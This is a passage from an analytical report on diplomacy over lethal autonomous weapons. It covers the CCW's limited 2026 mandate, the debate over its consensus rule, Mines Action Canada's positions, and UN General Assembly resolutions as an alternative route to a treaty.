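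The adopted final document supports the main point. 日本時事新聞 read the version on the UN disarmament office's website and found that the decision does not mention negotiating. It also found that states never adopted the conference's agenda or rules of procedure, which fits Løvold's report that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. The document does not record who objected or why.

Løvold says the planned instrument has "no clear content", which is a little harsh, since the group has to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to the weapons and how states should implement them. It must also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The group will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

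The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ministry had some reason to judge the result favourably, since a Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". What the group is meant to produce has progressed somewhat, from "possible measures" in 2021 to "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now an instrument. But all three mandates require consensus, and none is a mandate to negotiate. A single government can still block a recommendation for a protocol, either in the expert group or later at the 2028 annual meeting.

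### Hannon's comment

Mines Action Canada's known statements urge the CCW to hurry but do not attack the consensus rule. Its partners have been blunter about the results. Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* quotes Isabelle Jones of Stop Killer Robots, who said that the 2021 outcome "falls drastically short" and did not reflect the will of most states. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots wrote of the CCW's "longstanding issues" in reaching consensus on bold action. After the 2026 conference its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put civilians at risk. Mines Action Canada has no known reaction to the 2021 or 2026 outcome. It spoke early in the 2021 conference but was not among the closing speakers.

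The harshest criticism is a reader's comment under Løvold's article, posted on 21 November 2026 in the name of Paul Hannon. Mines Action Canada had announced that Hannon would retire in 2023, and the commenter does not claim to speak for the organisation, so the comment is best read as a personal view. The commenter argues that the CCW's interpretation of consensus gives any state a veto, and that the "expensive diplomatic body" has therefore "achieved nothing of substance since 1995". The commenter adds that other routes to a treaty remain open, "but they do not lead through the CCW".

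The point about the veto is correct, but the claim about history is too strong, because the CCW has produced two more protocols since Protocol IV. Amended Protocol II (1996) tightened the rules on landmines and booby traps. Its members still hold annual conferences, and their expert group also works on improvised explosive devices, according to United Nations documents. Protocol V (2003) covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Hannon had told the expert group in 2019 that states had made five additions to humanitarian law since Protocol IV. Hannon did not list them, but these two protocols are obvious candidates.

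Still, the complaint has some merit. The CCW has not banned a kind of weapon since 1995 or produced any protocol since 2003. Amended Protocol II, from the same Review Conference as Protocol IV, so disappointed supporters of a complete landmine ban that they negotiated one elsewhere. Protocol V mostly deals with clearing explosive remnants of war.

The consensus rule cannot fully explain this, because the CCW had the same rule in 1995 and 2003. The change is in how much the major powers will accept, and perhaps in how much they want the weapons. In 2021 Article 36, another member of the coalition, thought complaining about the CCW's procedures was "pointless". Its *CCW review conference will provide a foundation for negotiations regardless of outcome* recommended using the conference to assemble a group of states committed to a treaty. The paper also warned that low ambitions could make the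 mere survival of the talks look like a victory, which is roughly how the Swiss press release presented it five years later.

### The case for consensus

Japan defended the consensus rule in a submission to the UN in May 2024, arguing that rules on these weapons would be effective only if states made them by consensus and all the relevant countries took part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 agrees, adding that if China, Russia and North Korea stayed out of a treaty, Japan would have to follow the rules while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated.

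Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers, is the best evidence for this view. States agreed it by consensus, which is awkward for Mines Action Canada because the protocol is its favourite precedent and the consensus rule now obstructs its campaign. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

The consensus rule can also help supporters of strong law block weaker agreements. In 2011 the United States and other military powers wanted a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that would have been weaker than the 2008 ban. It failed because about fifty states refused to join a consensus, and campaigners welcomed the result.

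A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could have agreed to let the others negotiate one in November 2026 and then stayed out. The consensus rule therefore keeps the major powers in the talks but doesn't guarantee that they will accept the result. They joined Protocol IV after other states had narrowed it so far that it restricted them little. Russia's fight over the word "negotiate" suggests that it expects a treaty to cause it trouble even as a non-member, perhaps by damaging the reputation of the weapons and of those who use them.

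The consensus rule is worth its drawbacks if the United States and Russia might eventually accept meaningful binding limits. The record since 2021 gives little reason to expect this. In 2026, when support for a treaty had never been higher, the United States proposed a non-binding text and five more years of work.

### Treaties outside the CCW

Unlike Japan, Human Rights Watch concluded after the 2021 conference that willing governments could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW and without a consensus rule, either in a process of their own or under a mandate from the General Assembly. It pointed to the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, which states had negotiated this way.

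The three treaties have had very different effects. The nuclear weapons treaty is the least persuasive example, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The cluster munitions treaty has done more. Hannon told the expert group in 2019 that another government had just announced the destruction of its entire stockpile, joining a long list. Some of the states on that list had previously spoken in Geneva about their weapons reviews.

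The landmine treaty has the longest record, and for years even the large powers outside it faced a strong stigma against using mines, but that stigma is now under strain. Young campaigners with Mines Action Canada asked members of the treaty why it had become contentious to condemn any use of landmines. They also protested when the United States, which is outside the treaty, decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Japan worries about a very similar problem.

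A treaty that some countries refuse to join may work less well for autonomous weapons than for landmines or cluster munitions. A country that clears its own minefields makes its people safer whatever its neighbours do, but giving up autonomous weapons brings no such benefit, and the country's soldiers may still have to face them. Pressure on industry, which helped against cluster munitions, may also be harder to repeat. Banks can refuse to finance a cluster bomb factory, but autonomous weapons can use ordinary consumer electronics, as the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia did.

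## The General Assembly as another route

In 2016 the coalition was using the General Assembly mainly to press for more work at the CCW in Geneva. Hunt spoke in the First Committee on 12 October that year for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and asked for an expert group that would meet for four weeks in 2017. The CCW had held three weeks of informal talks in three years, and its Fifth Review Conference was two months away. More than 30 states had endorsed such a group at a preparatory meeting in September, and at least 17 supported the CCW's work during that autumn's First Committee debate. The coalition's list of the 17 includes China, France, Germany and Japan, but not Canada, the United States or Russia.

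According to Hunt, only one country was reluctant to create the group, partly because it feared raising expectations that the talks could not meet. Hunt did not name the country. Under the consensus rule, it could have blocked the group on its own, but it evidently relented in December. The group then met for one week in 2017 instead of four.

Hunt also said that the CCW "does not have to be the only multilateral venue", but the alternative Hunt mentioned was the UN's Human Rights Council, not the General Assembly. The UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions had already taken up autonomous weapons, and a human rights body can consider police weapons, which largely fall outside the CCW.

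### The joint statements of 2024 and 2025

Hunt spoke in the First Committee again on 16 October 2024, this time for 93 organisations. Mines Action Canada's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Humanitarian Disarmament* (2024) covers many kinds of weapons, from nuclear arms to cluster munitions, and has one paragraph on autonomous weapons. In it Hunt said that momentum towards a treaty had grown since 2023, and that states that wanted humans to keep control over the use of force should find the 2024 resolution "easy to support". In 2016 Hunt had wanted states to act in the CCW, but now asked for their votes in the Assembly and did not mention the CCW in the paragraph.

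In 2025 Mines Action Canada signed another joint statement, which Human Rights Watch published. Its only sentence on the subject is a complaint that progress on a treaty "is not keeping pace with technological developments". Nearly a hundred groups had to agree on each text, so both are general, and neither shows whether Mines Action Canada itself wants to move the negotiations to another forum. Hunt came closest to answering this in Geneva in September 2025, saying that the choice of forum was up to states.

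Mines Action Canada is not known to have made a statement in its own name in the First Committee or at the Assembly's consultations in May 2025. Its coalition, Stop Killer Robots, has continued to speak in the First Committee. Yanitra Kumaraguru delivered the coalition's statement on 17 October 2025, backing that year's resolution and warning about the use of autonomous weapons in peacetime as well as in war.

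### Four resolutions in four years

In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee. A year later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called for new law, and Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots, a group of states from several regions then drafted the first resolution on the subject, which the First Committee adopted on 1 November 2023. WILPF UK's *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed* called the resolution "a huge win", but its main practical result was a report by Guterres on the views of states and others.

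Guterres published the report in 2024 and used it to repeat the 2026 deadline. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting*, Wareham said the report showed "significant policy convergence on key elements". This is a campaigner's reading, and states still disagreed on whether those elements should be binding.

The second resolution, in 2024, created informal consultations in New York, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) calls a new forum. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) pointed out that this was the first time talks would include all states. But the coalition complained in *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) that a few "militarised states" had worked hard to lower the resolution's ambition. The final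 text left formal work on an instrument with the CCW for the time being.

Officials from 96 countries, about half of the UN's members, attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The talks had no power to make decisions. Campaigners repeated much of what they had said in Geneva, but in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Humanitarian Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Wareham also warned that the weapons could make it easier to start wars and could leave unexploded remnants.

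The third resolution called on the CCW in Geneva to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for a fourth resolution, according to the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The full Assembly votes on a resolution a few weeks after the First Committee does, and the totals change depending on which states take part. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* gives both results for 2024. According to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, the yes votes rose by five that year because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added theirs. The rise was larger in 2025, when the Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous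 weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 for | WILPF UK; *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Klare |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Stop Killer Robots; UN General Assembly |

The low figure of 152 in 2023 may only mean that some delegations were away, since the Assembly voted on 22 December.

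The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution in December 2024, while China, India, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained, and the threat from Russia is an obvious reason for their caution.

The United States supported the 2023 resolution but later opposed the Assembly's broader work on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the U.S. delegation's objection that a 2025 resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance of AI.

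Canada is in neither of the Padova centre's lists for 2024, so it almost certainly voted yes. But it was not among the 21 states that put forward the UN General Assembly draft in October 2025. That month Canada told the First Committee that it regretted "procedural blockages" in the CCW, but called the convention a critical instrument and welcomed the expert group's progress. The Government of Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025) also said that autonomous weapons must comply with humanitarian law, but it did not ask for a treaty. Canada can therefore vote for these resolutions without committing itself to what Mines Action Canada wants.

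Canada is not unusual in this. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules in November 2026, so about 60 of the 163 states that voted yes that autumn had not backed such rules. Some of them may not have taken a position on a treaty, but support for one is still smaller than the large majorities in New York suggest.

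### Russia's objection to changing forum

Russia explained in detail why it voted against the first resolution (UN General Assembly, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023). Its delegate called the CCW expert group "the only and best forum" because all the key states developing the technology take part, it decides by consensus, and it balances humanitarian concerns against defence needs. Russia argued that moving the subject to another body would divide the discussion and undermine the group. It also thought the draft resolution was one-sided because the text dwelt on risks and ignored the possibility that autonomous weapons would make fewer errors than human operators.

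The point about participation is serious, and Japan has made it too. But Russia said in the same speech that existing law needed no update and that it opposed any binding instrument, so it has reason to prefer the CCW, where it can block a treaty. Russia has also made the CCW harder to use. In November 2024 it blocked the rules of procedure at the annual meeting, and according to Stop Killer Robots, states lost much of the first day before continuing informally, without a livestream.

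The United States made a milder version of the argument when it voted yes in 2023. It expected Guterres's report to help the expert group, but it opposed any "parallel process" that would make the group less central. It said the CCW brought together diplomats with military, legal and technical experts, and that states should first clarify how existing law applied. It preferred to base that work on draft articles that Canada had co-written.

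Some governments want to keep the talks in Geneva for reasons other than protecting a veto. Singapore, which joined the CCW only in 2024, called the expert group "the appropriate forum" in October 2025, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025). Small governments may also struggle to send specialists to two sets of talks. But the duplication has been slight so far, because the New York consultations took two days in 2025, while the expert group met for ten.

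### What supporters see in the Assembly

Stop Killer Robots favours the Assembly mainly because it "cannot be stymied by abuse of consensus". The Assembly also includes every UN member, even those that have not joined the CCW. One of these, Malaysia, told the First Committee in October 2025 that it welcomed the May consultations and was ready to work with all states.

The point about membership is not very strong by itself, because states outside the CCW can attend its expert group or join the convention, as Singapore did. But observers are sometimes excluded. In November 2024, the group's chair discussed the rolling text at an informal meeting that was closed to NGOs and states outside the CCW. For Mines Action Canada, access may matter as much as the voting rule. In the 2024 joint statement, Hunt asked states to protect civil society's access to meetings.

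The Assembly can also discuss human rights and policing, which would help close the gap that Mines Action Canada found in weapons reviews. Some governments resist this in New York as well as in Geneva. Iran abstained in 2023 partly because the draft mentioned human rights, and Russia complained of an undue focus on human rights and ethics. But in the Assembly they could only withhold their votes, while in Geneva an objection can remove a passage.

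### What a resolution can do

An Assembly resolution cannot oblige a state to give up a weapon, but it can convene negotiations and set their length, place and participants. A 2023 draft resolution on ammunition, for example, provided for a five-day preparatory meeting in 2025 and a two-week meeting in New York in 2027, with NGOs as observers. The UN secretariat worked out what each would cost the UN budget, and states held the preparatory meeting. But the ammunition framework is voluntary, as Iran pointed out, so a mandate to meet does not necessarily lead to binding law.

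The treaty banning nuclear weapons came through the General Assembly, which voted in December 2016 to convene a conference on a ban. The conference adopted the treaty the following July. By October 2024 half of the UN's members had signed or joined it, according to the statement that Hunt read. But the nuclear-armed states stayed out, and states that build autonomous weapons could also stay out of a treaty on those weapons.

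States that lose a vote may also reject the result. In 2023 Cuba still complained that the Assembly had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, through a "premature vote" before the negotiations were finished. Cuba nevertheless co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. Egypt objected to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties partly because states had negotiated them outside the UN. An Assembly mandate would meet that objection, but Egypt was also unhappy with the Arms Trade Treaty because it thought the treaty lacked clear definitions.

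Resolutions can also put pressure on the CCW. On 17 November 2023, sixteen days after the First Committee's first vote, CCW states agreed to hold up to 20 days of meetings over two years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). The vote may have helped bring about this agreement, but the United States had already told the First Committee that it wanted a strong mandate for the group.

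Supporters of a treaty could probably pass a resolution to open negotiations. About 100 of the UN's 193 members support binding rules, and abstentions do not count as votes. It is less clear whether these countries want to use that majority. In October 2025 Algeria told the First Committee that a treaty could not wait, yet called the CCW expert group essential for negotiating it. El Salvador, which also wanted a binding instrument, had joined other countries in proposing a sixth CCW protocol.

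The CCW's decision in November 2026 to continue talks until 2028 may lead some states to reconsider where to negotiate. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the keenest states are "increasingly prepared" to go elsewhere if the CCW stays blocked, but that a separate process depends on what the next two years of talks produce. If those states wait for the result, negotiations outside the CCW are unlikely to start before late 2028, two years after Guterres's deadline for finishing them.
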